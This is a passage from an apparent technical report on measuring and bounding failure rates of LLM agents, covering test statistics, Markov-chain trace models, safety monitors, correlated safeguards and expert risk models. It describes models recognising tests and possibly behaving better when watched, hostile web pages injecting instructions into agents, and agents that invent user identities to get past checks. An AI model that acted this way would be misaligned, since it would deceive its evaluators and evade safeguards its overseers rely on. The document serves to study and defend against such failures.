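Even within one company, an agent's success depends heavily on the kind of work. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) gives figures from its own staff's use of agents. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that the agents succeeded on 79% of checks on training runs but failed on 75% of complex coding tasks for the software that runs finished language models. With the same agents, a team whose work is four-fifths checks and one-fifth such coding would have a success rate of 68%, which would fall to 36% if the proportions were reversed.

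Benchmarks tend to favour tasks that a computer can mark, and real work is often messier. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compared horizons extrapolated from benchmark scores with internal data from OpenAI and Google. At 80% success, the benchmark-based horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's and 41 times as long as Google's. Faisal gives Naam's figures for real work as about 16 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google. The comparison is rough because Naam inferred the benchmark horizons from a general capability index, and employees may ask for impossible things. But those problems would have to be very large to explain a gap of more than thirtyfold.

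METR (2026) found that horizons were 40 to 100 times shorter for tasks that require an agent to operate a computer by looking at the screen than for software tasks. The research group Epoch AI gave six recent language models tasks from its own work, and none met the standard it expects of its employees, as Hong (2026) reports in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* GPT-6.2 Astra scored 17 points below Claude Fable 5.2, although the two are roughly level on Epoch's index of benchmark results.

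These studies measure whether agents finish their work. Rates of policy violations could vary more or less between settings than completion rates do. The vendor can find out by testing the agent on the deployer's own tasks. A deployer that can't share its records could run the test itself.

### Errors in judging

Each run has to be judged a success or a failure, and the answer key used to judge it can be wrong. Earlier researchers found wrong answers or ambiguous instructions in 24 of the 50 airline tasks in τ-bench, a widely used customer service benchmark. Rabanser and colleagues used only the other 26 tasks, on which agents were considerably more accurate than on the full set.

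For rare failures, a judge that is nearly always right can still be nearly useless. Suppose the agent really does violate policy in 1 of 10,000 tasks. An AI judge catches 80% of violations and wrongly flags 0.5% of tasks that were fine. (These figures are invented, but a judge that accurate would be good by most standards.) In a test of 30,000 tasks, the averages would be:

| | Tasks | Flagged by the judge |
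|---|---|---|
| Violations | 3 | 2.4 |
| No violation | 29,997 | 150 |
| Total | 30,000 | 152 |

The vendor would report a rate of about 1 in 200, fifty times the true one. It could try to correct for this. If f is the false alarm rate and m the miss rate, then

true rate = (reported rate − f) / (1 − m − f)

But the correction requires the vendor to know the false alarm rate, f, very precisely. If the vendor believes f is 0.49% when it is really 0.5%, the formula gives a failure rate of 2.3 in 10,000. If the vendor believes f is 0.52%, the formula gives a negative number. Even measuring f with a standard error of 0.01 percentage points, which is as large as the claimed failure rate, would take about half a million tasks that people had already checked.

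Having people review the 152 flagged tasks takes much less time. At five minutes each, the review takes about 13 hours and removes the false alarms, assuming the reviewers are right, but it doesn't catch violations that the judge missed. Spot checks of unflagged tasks don't help much with those. Even if people checked 3,000 and found no violations, that would show only that the judge misses violations in fewer than 1 in 1,000 tasks, and that limit is ten times the claimed rate.

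The vendor can instead plant violations and see how many the judge finds. If it finds 80 of 100, the Clopper-Pearson upper bound on its miss rate is about 28%. If the reviewers then find no real violations among the flagged tasks, the zero-failure bound of 1 in 10,000 weakens to 1 in 7,200, or 28 violations a month. The combined confidence is somewhat below 95% because both bounds must hold. The planted violations must be as hard to spot as real ones, which is difficult to arrange if the judge makes the same errors as the agent in applying the policy.

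### Language models that recognise a test

An agent may behave better in a test than in real use because it can tell the difference. Needham and colleagues showed language models transcripts from tests and from real use and asked which were which (*Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated*, 2025). Given one of each, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro would rate the test transcript as more likely to be a test about 83% of the time, compared with 92% for people. Both recognised tests more easily when the transcript showed an agent at work than when it showed an ordinary chat.

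A language model that recognises a test does not always act differently, but it may. Suppose the refund agent recognises 90% of the 30,000 test tasks and follows the policy perfectly on those because it recognises them. Only the other 3,000 provide evidence about its normal behaviour, so a clean result supports a bound of 1 in 1,000, or 200 violations a month. If it recognised every task, the result would provide no such evidence, however many tasks the test included.

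Running more tests of the same kind does not help if the agent can tell them from real work. Obvious clues include customers with placeholder names and databases with only five entries. The vendor has to make the tests harder to recognize, for example by replaying real requests as Williams and colleagues did for GPT-5.4, or monitor the agent in actual use.

### Ranges of probability and sampled conversations

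Forecasting an agent's failures from test results requires combining them with the deployer's operating conditions, which are also uncertain. Suppose the refund agent fails on 1 in 50,000 routine requests and 1 in 1,000 disputed ones. If disputes make up between 5% and 15% of the deployer's tasks, the overall failure rate is between 0.7 and 1.7 in 10,000. The deployer should expect 14 to 33 violations a month, and more testing won't narrow that range unless the deployer also learns more about its mix of requests.

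Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues' method, HIP-LLM, includes this mix in the calculation. It also accepts a range of starting beliefs about the failure rates, since experts can seldom justify one exact set. It therefore gives a range for how confident one can be that the system will complete a stated number of future tasks without failing.

In a simplified version, an optimistic assessor starts with a belief equivalent to having seen one failure in 100,000 earlier tasks, and a sceptic starts with the equivalent of one in 1,000. The agent then completes 30,000 test tasks without a failure. After Bayesian updating, the sceptic gives a 76% chance that the next 10,000 tasks will contain no failure, and the optimist gives 93%. Reporting "76% to 93%" shows the deployer how much the estimate still depends on the assessor's starting belief. However, the range covers only the starting beliefs included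 in the calculation, and both assessors assume that the test tasks were representative.

A customer service agent may refuse a request nine times and give way on the tenth. One way to bound this risk is to multiply probabilities, as for the steps of a task. If each reply is acceptable with probability at least 99%, whatever came before, then all 20 replies in a conversation are acceptable with probability at least about 82%. Such bounds weaken exponentially as conversations get longer. *Certified Multi-Turn Robustness for LLM Safety via Compositional Bounds and Safety Persistence* (2026) tightens them by sorting turns into types and tracking how the margin of safety changes during a conversation. In experiments on six language models, the observed safety was better than the bounds.

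Testers can avoid the multiplication by treating a whole conversation as one trial. C3LLM, a method that Wang and colleagues published in 2025, does this for catastrophic risks such as help with building weapons. It links dangerous questions of similar meaning in a network, so that a path through the network makes a plausible conversation. *Lumos* (2025), which introduces a programming language for claims of this kind, shows how to write C3LLM as a short program that draws independent samples and applies the Clopper-Pearson method to the number of failures. The resulting bounds are valid for conversations drawn from that network. Real users follow other paths, so a deployer would have to build the network from its own customers' conversations before it could interpret the bound as a monthly rate.

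### Extrapolating to rare failures

None of these methods helps much when a failure is too rare to appear in a test of practical size. Anthropic researchers proposed a way around this in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025). A language model that refuses a dangerous request once may still have a small chance of complying if asked again. The researchers call this chance the request's elicitation probability. They measure it for many requests, find how quickly the number of requests falls as the probability rises, and extrapolate to requests with higher probabilities than any they tested.

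Suppose a vendor tests 10,000 refund requests and finds 100 with at least a 1 in 10,000 chance of a violation, and 10 with at least a 1 in 1,000 chance. Each tenfold increase in risk makes such requests ten times rarer, which plots as a straight line when both scales are logarithmic. Extending the line two more steps suggests that 1 request in 100,000 has at least a 1 in 10 chance of a violation. The deployer would get about two of those a month, though the vendor's test would probably contain none.

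Small changes in the counts change the forecast a lot. If the vendor had found 6 requests in the riskier group instead of 10, the same calculation would predict about 0.4 dangerous requests a month. With 15, it would predict about 7. The paper's method chooses the form of the line using extreme-value theory, the statistics of maxima such as record floods. That gives a better reason for the shape, but the forecast still depends on the few riskiest requests in the sample.

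The forecast also assumes that the test requests resemble later ones. The researchers hope this will hold for many kinds of risk, and suggest collecting test requests from previous usage or a small trial release. They propose updating the forecasts during deployment, when developers can check whether the straight line still fits. Developers can also search deliberately for requests that cause the failure. This can find dangers that random sampling would miss, but it doesn't measure how often customers will run into them.

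Williams and colleagues are among the few to have checked pre-release forecasts against later use. The browser-tool misuse described earlier was about 20 times as common as they had forecast. If the refund vendor's estimate were too low by the same factor, the deployer would have about 400 violations a month instead of 20.

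## Failure probabilities computed from a model of the agent

A test that counts failed tasks uses only the outcome from each trace, but the trace also records what the agent did at every step. Researchers can use those records to build a risk model of how the agent moves through a task, then calculate how likely the task is to end in failure. When they have no suitable traces, for instance because the failure is a cyberattack that nobody has yet carried out, they can ask experts for the probabilities instead. Both methods can give figures for untested conditions, and both can be badly wrong while looking as precise as a test result.

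### Turning traces into a Markov chain

A Markov chain is a set of states with a fixed probability of moving from each one to each of the others. The next move depends only on the present state, not on how the agent got there. TraceToChain, a method from *Measuring the Unmeasurable* (2026), builds a chain from an agent's traces in four stages:

1. Describe each step by its features, such as the type of tool, any error code and whether the agent was retrying.
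2. Group similar steps into clusters. Each cluster becomes a state, such as "plan", "tool call" or "retry".
3. Count how often each state leads to each of the others, to success or to failure, and turn the counts into probabilities.
4. Solve for the probability that a task ends in failure.

Suppose the refund agent has two working states, Plan and Tool, and that a policy violation counts as failure and ends the task.

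| From | To | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| Plan | Tool | 0.9 |
| Plan | Success | 0.1 |
| Tool | Plan | 0.999 |
| Tool | Failure | 0.001 |

Let f be the chance that an agent now in Plan will eventually fail. To fail, it must call a tool, and then either fail at once or return to Plan, where its chance of failing is f again:

f = 0.9 × (0.001 + 0.999f)

Solving this gives f = 0.0009 / 0.1009, or about 0.9%. At 200,000 tasks a month, that is roughly 1,800 violations. The rate per task is this high because the agent makes about nine tool calls per task, and each goes wrong about once in 1,000. The vendor's claim of 1 in 10,000 tasks would require tool calls to fail no more than about once in 90,000.

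With more states there is one such equation for each, and a computer solves them together. If the matrix Q holds the probabilities of moving between working states, and the vector r holds the probability of failing from each, the failure probabilities are

(I − Q)⁻¹ r

where I is the identity matrix. The inverse matrix gives the average number of visits to each state before the task ends. In the example, the agent visits Tool 8.92 times on average, and 8.92 × 0.001 is again 0.9%.

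This formula also shows a limit of the method. Average visits per task multiplied by failures per visit equals failures per task, so if the vendor uses complete traces and raw counts, the calculated chance of eventual failure is exactly the share of traces that failed. A chain fitted to 30,000 tasks with no failures would give a failure probability of zero.

TraceToChain avoids zeros by smoothing, which means adding one imaginary observation to every possible move. With m working states, the probability of moving from state i to state j becomes

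(moves from i to j + 1) / (all moves from i + m + 2)

where the 2 stands for the two possible endings. This is reasonable for common events, but for rare failures the imaginary observations can outweigh the real ones. Each state gets one imaginary failure, so 30,000 clean tasks produce a calculated failure probability of about m / 30,000, provided the agent visits every state often. With two states that is 1 in 15,000, or 13 violations a month. With ten states it is 1 in 3,000, or 67 a month, although the agent and the test results are the same. The method is better suited to agents that fail often, like the refund agent in the paper's opening example, which succeeds on 72% of tasks.

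### Step limits and changes to the agent

A chain is more useful for questions that a simple count can't answer. Suppose the deployer wants to cut off any task that takes too many steps. The worked chain gives these results:

| Step limit | Succeeded | Violated policy | Cut off | Violations a month |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 41% | 0.37% | 59% | 740 |
| 20 | 65% | 0.58% | 35% | 1,170 |
| 40 | 87% | 0.79% | 12% | 1,570 |
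| None | 99% | 0.89% | 0% | 1,780 |

A vendor that stopped every test at 20 steps could fill in the first two rows by counting. It would need the chain for the other two, and would have to assume that the agent behaves the same way at step 35 as at step 5. Khanal and colleagues found meltdowns on long tasks, which is a reason to doubt that assumption.

The vendor can also estimate the effect of a change before testing it. If new instructions let the agent finish from Plan 20% of the time instead of 10%, it makes about four tool calls per task instead of nine, and the failure probability falls to 0.40%. Halving the failure rate of each tool call gives 0.45%, so shortening the tasks helps slightly more. *Measuring the Unmeasurable* recommends using such calculations to decide which changes are worth a new test.

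They don't replace the test, because a change in one place can alter what the agent does elsewhere. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues, 2026), a survey of methods for specifying and enforcing safe behaviour, describes an experiment on customer-service tasks in which safeguards blocked up to 94% of unsafe actions. In most settings the agents still completed fewer than 5% of tasks both safely and correctly, because they found other unsafe routes, such as inventing user identities to get past a check. A chain fitted before the safeguards were added would not have included those routes.

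### Checking whether the chain fits

TraceToChain makes four assumptions:

- Every task eventually ends.
- The equations have a unique solution, which follows if every task ends.
- Every task starts in the same state.
- Repeated runs are independent.

Runs need to be independent only for calculations about several attempts, such as the chance that all eight succeed. GPT-4o's customer-service results were far from what would be expected if its runs were independent, and the paper suggests treating such gaps as a warning that runs share some hidden cause.

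The method also requires the next move to depend only on the present state, and it includes two tests of this requirement. The first compares the chain with one in which the next move also depends on the previous state. The simpler chain fails this test if the extra memory improves the fit by more than the added complexity warrants. The second compares the number of steps that successful tasks took with the number the chain predicts.

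These checks can reject a chain, which is an advantage over a number whose assumptions come with no test. In one simulation, the researchers generated 15 sets of traces in which the next move depended on two earlier states. The check on memory rejected the simple chain for all 15 sets, but the check on step counts accepted it every time. The step-count check also uses only successful tasks, so it can't reveal an error in when or how the agent fails.

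The main experiment used seven simulated agents based on well-known frameworks such as ReAct and AutoGPT. The researchers generated 400 traces for each agent, fitted a chain to half of them and compared its predictions with the other half. All seven chains passed this test. Across step limits up to 50, the predicted and actual shares of tasks completed differed by at most 5.3 percentage points.

Some of that error is probably chance, since each comparison used only 200 traces. But the error is 530 times the vendor's claimed failure rate, so an experiment of this size can't test whether the method works for failures that rare. The simulated traces came from Markov chains with some noise added, so the experiment shows that TraceToChain can recover a chain when one exists, but not that LLM agents behave like Markov chains. The paper leaves raw traces from τ-bench and SWE-bench, a programming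 benchmark, for later work because those traces need consistent descriptions of each step.

### Hostile pages hidden inside a state

Even a chain that fits perfectly can hide a serious risk. Suppose 1% of the refund agent's tool calls open a hostile web page, where hidden instructions make it violate policy 9.01% of the time. The other 99% of calls fail only 0.01% of the time. The average failure rate is

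0.01 × 0.0901 + 0.99 × 0.0001 = 0.001

The worked chain already uses this figure, so the fitted chain is identical and still gives a failure probability of 0.9%. If hostile pages turn up at random, both of TraceToChain's checks should normally pass. With 100,000 tasks, the 95% confidence interval for the failure probability would be about 0.83% to 0.95%.

Now suppose attackers plant more pages, and hostile ones rise to 10% of tool calls. The failure rate per call becomes

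0.1 × 0.0901 + 0.9 × 0.0001 = 0.0091

and the failure probability per task rises to about 7.6%. The deployer would have about 15,100 violations a month instead of 1,800. The original interval gives no warning of this. It describes how much the estimate might vary between samples of tasks collected under the old conditions, and more traces would only have narrowed it around 0.9%.

If the chain had had separate states for hostile and ordinary pages, the deployer could have raised the share of hostile pages to 10% and solved the equations again. That requires someone to recognise the distinction before it matters. Here they probably could have, because hostile pages caused 90% of the violations in the original traces, and anyone reading the failed traces would have seen the pattern. The pattern would be much harder to see with only two or three failures to read.

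Choosing states automatically does not necessarily solve the problem. In *TriCEGAR*, Koohestani, Görpelioğlu and colleagues (2026) divide steps into states using recorded facts, such as whether a program has passed its tests, and pick the divisions that best predict which tool the agent will call next. They tested this on a simple agent that reads and writes files, using 1,000 normal traces and 1,000 with planted anomalies. The method detected traces of unusual length and traces with an unusual balance of reading and writing, but it also raised many false alarms about the balance. The researchers suspect that some states combine different patterns of behaviour, and they have not finished the part of the method that would split those states.

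Even a finished version might put hostile and ordinary pages in the same state if the agent usually calls the same tool after either. *ATLAS* (2026) uses a language model to help turn traces into states. This might capture differences in page content, but the chain would depend on that language model's judgement.

### ProbGuard's guarantee

*ProbGuard* (Wang, Poskitt and colleagues, 2025) uses a Markov chain to warn of danger while an agent is working. Experts first choose the facts that define a state. For a household robot, these might be whether the stove is on, whether the robot is in the kitchen and whether it has been away too long. A monitor learns the chain from earlier traces. At each step of a new task, it calculates the chance that the robot will stay safe, and warns or stops the robot if that chance falls below a threshold.

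In simulated household tasks, an agent running on OpenAI's GPT-4o mini behaved unsafely 40.6% of the time without the monitor. With warnings at the strictest threshold, this fell to 14.1%, and task completion fell from 59.4% to 47.7%. Stopping the agent instead of warning it cut unsafe behaviour to 2.6%, but the agent then completed only 10.4% of tasks.

The method comes with a mathematical guarantee. If there are enough traces, then

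P(|calculated probability − true probability| ≤ ε) ≥ 1 − δ

Here ε is the largest error the user will accept, and δ is the chance of exceeding it. Suppose ε is 0.1, δ is 0.05 and the calculated chance of staying safe is 85%. The guarantee then supports a range of 75% to 95%, and ranges calculated this way miss the true value at most 5% of the time.

The guarantee assumes that the agent is a Markov chain over the states the experts chose. It covers sampling error from having a limited number of traces, but not a poor choice of states, as Wang, Poskitt and colleagues acknowledge. In the hostile-page example, the vendor could bring the estimate as close to 0.9% as it liked by collecting enough traces, and the guarantee would hold. If hostile pages then became more common, the guarantee would no longer apply, because the agent would no longer be following the chain that produced the traces.

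The guarantee also requires a lot of data, partly because small errors in modeling individual moves can add up to a large error over a whole task. With ε at 0.1 and δ at 0.05, the household chains would need between 530 and about 100,000 traces. Wang, Poskitt and colleagues used 30 per scenario, so their results are evidence that the monitor can be useful but don't show that its probabilities meet the guarantee. In their driving tests, where a car almost always stayed in the same state from one moment to the next, the errors added up so much that the researchers switched to a weaker guarantee covering a single safety property, which needs 185 to 1,016 traces.

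The lower of those figures is what a standard formula for estimating one probability gives:

ln(2/δ) / (2ε²) = ln(40) / 0.02 ≈ 185

An error of 0.1 is too large to support the vendor's claim because it is a thousand times the claimed failure rate. Reducing ε to 0.0001 would require 184 million traces under the formula. The zero-failure bound requires only 30,000 clean tasks, because the formula also has to cover true probabilities near one half, where estimates vary most. ProbGuard's guarantee can therefore help a monitor distinguish a 60% chance of staying safe from a 90% chance, but the vendor should support its claim by counting failures.

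### Probabilistic model checking

ProbGuard computes its probabilities with PRISM, a probabilistic model checker, and the model it checks is the Markov chain. A user writes a formal question, such as "What is the probability of reaching Failure within 20 steps?", and the program calculates the answer. That answer is extremely accurate for the chain, but its accuracy for the agent depends on how closely the chain matches the agent's behavior.

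In *AgentGuard*, Koohestani (2025) proposes updating the calculation as the agent works. AgentGuard uses a Markov decision process, which leaves the agent's choice of tool open and assigns probabilities only to the results. It can then find the highest or lowest chance of an outcome over all possible ways of choosing tools. Developers have to define the states by hand. Koohestani presents the system as a proof of concept, using an agent that repairs software bugs.

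Readers need to check which extreme such a system reports. The TriCEGAR prototype calculates the highest possible chance of success and the lowest possible chance of failure, which are both best cases. A deployer that wants a limit on violations needs the highest possible chance of failure.

Researchers have also applied model checking to the text a language model produces. A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time and assigns a probability to every possible next token. Gross, Spieker and Gotlieb (2025), in *Bounded PCTL Model Checking of Large Language Model Outputs*, use those probabilities to build a chain in which each state is a possible piece of text. They can then calculate, for example, how likely the text is to show gender bias, without estimating that likelihood from samples.

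The number of possible texts grows so quickly with length that the method follows only the most likely tokens, up to a fixed length, and groups everything else into a single remainder. If it keeps 90% of the probability at each token, it covers only 0.9¹⁰, or 35%, of the total after ten tokens. To leave out no more than 1 in 10,000 over ten tokens, it would have to keep 99.999% at each one. An agent's trace can contain thousands of tokens, so this method can't yet support a figure like the vendor's.

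Probabilistic methods are still rare in research on agent safety. Dantas and colleagues surveyed 38 studies and found only one that used them, ProbGuard. The real number is somewhat higher, because a repeat of their search found ten eligible papers they had missed, including AgentGuard. Dantas and colleagues also gave the lowest certainty grade to the evidence for seven of the field's nine main claims, because each rested on only one or two studies in narrow settings.

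### Scenario models filled in by experts

For failures that leave no useful set of traces, such as AI-assisted attacks on power stations, researchers lay out the steps of a possible attack or accident and ask experts how likely each step is.

This approach resembles a nuclear fault tree. *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues, 2025) explains that the nuclear method doesn't transfer directly, because a neural network doesn't divide into parts with known failure rates and an AI system may fail in ways its designers never considered. The paper's version starts from the system's capabilities, knowledge and access. Assessors trace how each of these could lead to harm and estimate likelihood and severity in broad bands, for example by order of magnitude. They record their evidence and assumptions, and a workbook combines the estimates into a report card.

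A band from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10,000 tasks would mean between 2 and 20 violations a month. That is too coarse to compare two good agents, but it would distinguish either of them from an agent that fails once in 100 tasks. When the experts have little data, a band also reflects their uncertainty better than a precise figure.

*The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) argues that published risk estimates for AI mostly stop at measuring capabilities. A high score on a hacking benchmark suggests that harm is more likely, but someone still has to estimate who would use the ability, which targets they would attack and how much damage they would do.

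*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) attempts this for cyberattacks. The researchers divide each attack into steps and use threat reports, past cases and expert review to estimate how likely each step is to succeed without AI. They then estimate how much AI help would change those figures. Nine cybersecurity experts estimated these changes for one scenario. The researchers also experimented with using language models as experts, to produce more estimates than the human experts had time for, and had one human expert look for implausible answers.

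*A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* describes the procedure the human experts followed, which is called IDEA for "investigate, discuss, estimate, aggregate". The experts study the question and answer it separately, discuss their differences and revise their answers, which the organisers combine. Each expert gives a range as well as a best guess, because people tend to be too sure of single numbers. The experts answer for a few set levels of AI ability, since nobody knows a formula that turns a benchmark score into a probability of success.

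The organisers combine the steps by Monte Carlo simulation. A computer draws a value for each step from the experts' ranges, multiplies the values and repeats this thousands of times. Suppose experts gave the refund deployer these estimates:

| | Best guess | 90% range |
|---|---|---|
| Share of tasks with a fraudulent refund request | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 100 |
| Chance that the agent agrees to the refund | 5% | 1% to 25% |
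| Chance that the payment check misses it | 10% | 2.5% to 40% |

Multiplying the best guesses gives one forbidden refund in 200,000 tasks, or one a month. If the three quantities vary independently and each follows a lognormal distribution (a common choice for such ranges), 90% of the simulated results fall between one refund every two years and 23 a month. The average is about six a month, well above the best guess, because a few bad combinations produce very many refunds.

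Independence is doubtful here too. If more skilled fraudsters would raise all three quantities together, the top of the range could reach 200 a month. Touzet and colleagues point out that published attempts to quantify AI risk tend to leave out such dependencies. Unlike Solko-Breslin and colleagues' limits, which hold under any correlation, a simple product of expert estimates can be wrong when the quantities are correlated.

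### Direct and decomposed estimates

The deployer could skip the table and ask the same experts how many forbidden refunds it should expect each month. People disagree about whether breaking the question down gives a better answer.

Supporters of decomposition argue that narrow questions are easier to answer. Experts who discuss a specific step are also more likely to have the same scenario in mind, so the organisers can tell a real disagreement from a misunderstanding. Because the assumptions are explicit, a reader who thinks the payment check is worse than the experts believe can change the estimate for that step and see how the total changes, which a single overall estimate doesn't allow.

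Critics reply that the organisers choose the structure, and that experts may disagree about it most. A fixed list of steps can also leave out how people react. If fraud becomes profitable, more people will try it, and if losses grow, the deployer will tighten its checks. An expert can account for both reactions in an overall estimate, but three fixed probabilities do not reflect them.

Experiments give some support to each side. *Algorithmic Transparency in Forecasting Support Systems* (2024) reviews studies in which people made better predictions, usually of sales or similar figures, after separating a series of numbers into its trend and its seasonal pattern. But sales forecasters can see those patterns in past data and soon learn whether their forecasts were right, while experts on AI misuse usually have neither advantage.

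*Forecasting Adversarial Actions Using Judgment Decomposition-Recomposition* (2024) is a closer comparison because it tested predictions of what an opponent would do. It compared people's direct estimates with estimates rebuilt from the same people's answers to narrower questions, using four formulas. Overall, rebuilding improved the forecasts of the worst respondents and harmed those of the best. With one of the formulas, the direct estimates were almost always better. Rebuilding may therefore be safer for a panel of mixed ability, while proven forecasters might do better with the direct question.

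The deployer can ask both questions and compare the answers. If the experts expect 20 forbidden refunds a month but multiplying their figures for the separate steps gives one a month, the table is probably missing something, such as honest customers whose requests the agent misunderstands.

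## Correlated failures, attackers and updates

Multiplying the failure rates of an agent and its payment check, or of two payment checks, gives the correct probability of both failing only if they fail independently. Even a correct failure rate for the whole system can stop applying once attackers choose the inputs or the vendor releases a new version.

### When safeguards fail together

Suppose two safeguards check every refund, and each misses 1% of the forbidden ones. As with the repeated runs in *The Six Sigma Agent*, both miss 1 forbidden refund in 10,000 if they fail independently, but 1 in 100 if they always miss the same refunds, perhaps because both use the same language model. If an agent attempts 2,000 forbidden refunds a month, an average of one gets through every five months in the first case and 20 every month in the second.

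Correlation can also reduce risk. Suppose the agent has to redact two documents before emailing them, and each redaction fails 1% of the time. One failure is enough to leak something, so the customer is better off if both failures happen on the same occasion. If the two failure probabilities are p and q, the possible range in each case is:

| | Harm requires both failures | With p = q = 1% | Harm requires only one | With p = q = 1% |
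|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest possible | max(0, p + q − 1) | 0 | max(p, q) | 1% |
| Independent | pq | 0.01% | p + q − pq | 1.99% |
| Highest possible | min(p, q) | 1% | min(1, p + q) | 2% |

The lowest and highest values are called Fréchet bounds. Assuming independence can understate the risk a hundredfold with two backups, which is the error the beta factor corrects for diesel generators. With two redactions, the same assumption gives an estimate that is at most slightly too low but may be almost double the true risk.

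The overlap between language models' errors has to be measured. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) compared the errors of more than 350 models. On one set of benchmark questions, two models that both answered wrongly gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. Models that shared a developer or an architecture made more similar errors, but the most accurate models had highly correlated errors even when they shared neither. Buying a second safeguard from a different company may therefore help less than a deployer hopes.

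The deployer can measure how often two safeguards would miss the same forbidden refund, which the 60% figure doesn't show. If the deployer plants 10,000 forbidden refunds, the first safeguard should miss about 100. Suppose the second safeguard then misses 30 of those 100. Together they would miss about 0.3% of forbidden refunds, or 6 a month, thirty times the figure for independent safeguards.

### A bound that holds under any correlation

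If nobody has measured the overlap, the deployer can calculate the worst case. Solko-Breslin and colleagues, most of them at Google DeepMind, built a monitor that does this for each tool call an agent makes. It pauses the call and uses written rules to identify which earlier files, messages and tool results the call depends on. It then calculates the highest probability of a violation that any correlation could produce, and blocks the call if that exceeds a set limit.

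In an example from Solko-Breslin and colleagues, a user gives an agent unreleased revenue figures, then asks it to draft a press release from them. To do so, the agent tries to send both messages to an outside service. A classifier gives the first message a 0.45 chance of containing protected company information and the second a 0.25 chance. A monitor that checks each message separately against a limit of 0.5 lets both through. But the chance that at least one contains protected information is 1 − 0.55 × 0.75, or 0.59, if the two are independent. It could be as high as 0.70, if the messages never both contain such information, or as low as 0.45, if the second contains it only when the first does. If the limit on this combined chance were 0.6, a monitor using the 0.59 figure would let the messages through, while one using the worst-case figure of 0.70 would block them.

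Both kinds of dependence can affect the same task. Suppose an agent redacts file A, joins it to an unredacted file B and emails the result to a supplier. File A has a 90% chance of containing sensitive data, file B has a 20% chance, and the redaction tool fails 10% of the time. If these events are independent, the chance of a leak is 27.2%. In the worst case, the tool fails only when A is sensitive and B is not, so the chance of a leak is 10% + 20% = 30%. A tool that missed something once will probably miss it again, so running it on A a second time would probably leave a failure rate above the 1% that independence implies.

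The exact calculation considers every combination of facts being true or false, and the number of combinations doubles with each added fact. The researchers therefore use an approximation that tracks only the probability of each fact and of each pair of facts. They prove that its result is never below the exact worst case, though it can be higher.

They tested the approximation on recorded agent runs from two benchmarks, leaving out the most complex runs. With a limit of 0.2, a monitor that assumed independence allowed 40% of the actions it should have blocked on one benchmark and 12% on the other. The new method allowed none of these actions and blocked nothing unnecessarily. Each check took 0.2 to 0.3 seconds on average. The researchers then added the information that sensitive files tend to occur together, which lowers the worst case. With this change, 39% of the blocks by the monitor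 that assumed independence were unnecessary, compared with 2% for the new method.

These results show that the approximation is close to the exact worst case and that assuming independence can cause errors in both directions. They don't show how many leaks the monitor would prevent in a real company, because the researchers generated the probabilities at random and counted an action as unsafe if its exact worst-case risk exceeded the limit.

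The worst-case bound also becomes less useful as tasks get longer. In a task with 100 tool calls that each have a 1% chance of causing a leak, the chance of at least one leak is 63% if the calls fail independently, but the worst-case bound is 100%. A monitor using that bound would block every such task. Agents that write their own scripts add another problem, because nobody can specify in advance what each script does to sensitive data.

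### Dividing safety among layers

*A Three-Layer Probabilistic Assume-Guarantee Architecture Is Structurally Required* proposes dividing responsibility for an agent's safety among three separately tested layers. In its example, a caregiver asks a robot to visit three rooms, bring water if needed and not disturb anyone during rest periods. The user layer checks the plan against the request and the rules before the robot looks at its surroundings. The operational layer uses sensor data to decide whether the robot may act, and blocks a visit to a room where a clinical procedure is under way. The functional layer controls the robot as it moves.

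Each layer has a contract, which states what the layer assumes and what it then guarantees with a given probability. One layer's guarantee becomes the next layer's assumption. If U, O and F mean that the user, operational and functional layers each keep their guarantee, the probability that all three do is

P(U and O and F) = P(U) × P(O given U) × P(F given U and O)

The second and third probabilities have to come from plans that passed the earlier layers. If the vendor knows only how often each layer succeeds overall, the Fréchet bound gives

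P(U and O and F) ≥ P(U) + P(O) + P(F) − 2

If each of the three layers fails once in 10,000 tasks, at least one could fail in as many as 3 of every 10,000 tasks, or 60 a month for the deployer. The risks add up because each layer guards against a different danger, so none can make up for another's failure. To be sure of meeting the vendor's claim however the failures are correlated, each layer would have to fail no more than once in 30,000 tasks.

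The paper argues that every agent needs all three layers, because the information each one checks becomes available at a different time. This argument is convincing for a robot, but a refund agent has no movements to control, so the third layer would have little to check. The paper doesn't settle how to estimate each layer's probability from traces that aren't independent, or how to extend the contracts to several agents working together.

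### When clean tests lower confidence

Correlation between test results can make a clean test record weaker evidence of reliability. In the usual calculation, every task without a failure increases confidence. But Salako and Zhao (2022) show in *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* that an assessor who has some doubt that the results are independent can become less confident after a long enough run of successes.

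Suppose an assessor is 75% confident that the agent fails at most once in 100,000 tasks, and wants to know whether it meets the vendor's claimed failure rate of 1 in 10,000. The assessor also thinks there is a 5% chance that test results are completely dependent, so that all tests pass or all fail. Following Salako and Zhao's approach, the assessor assumes the least favourable failure rates that fit these beliefs.

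| Tasks without a failure | Confidence in the claim, assuming independence | Confidence with 5% doubt about independence |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 75% | 75% |
| 10,000 | 88% | 85% |
| 30,000 | 98% | 90% |
| 100,000 | Over 99.9% | 85% |
| 300,000 | Over 99.9% | 43% |

Confidence falls in the last column because even the good agent, which fails once in 100,000 tasks, has only a 5% chance of completing 300,000 without a failure. Completely dependent results would easily explain a clean run of any length. In practice, this may mean that the tests are too easy or that the judge is missing failures.

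The fall in confidence depends on the pessimistic assumption that a good agent's failure rate is exactly 1 in 100,000 tasks. If the assessor thinks the system may have no faults at all, as with simple reactor protection software, confidence keeps rising but levels off. If the assessor starts with 70% confidence that there are no faults and 10% that the results are positively correlated, confidence can't exceed 87.5%, however many tests the system passes. An LLM agent is unlikely to be faultless, but it could easily be much better than its target. A surprisingly clean record therefore gives the deployer reason to check the test, but not necessarily to distrust the agent.

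A few failures can even help if they are isolated, because they show that the test can detect failures and that one result doesn't determine the next. Salako and Zhao found that confidence can then eventually approach certainty, although each failure greatly increases the number of tests needed.

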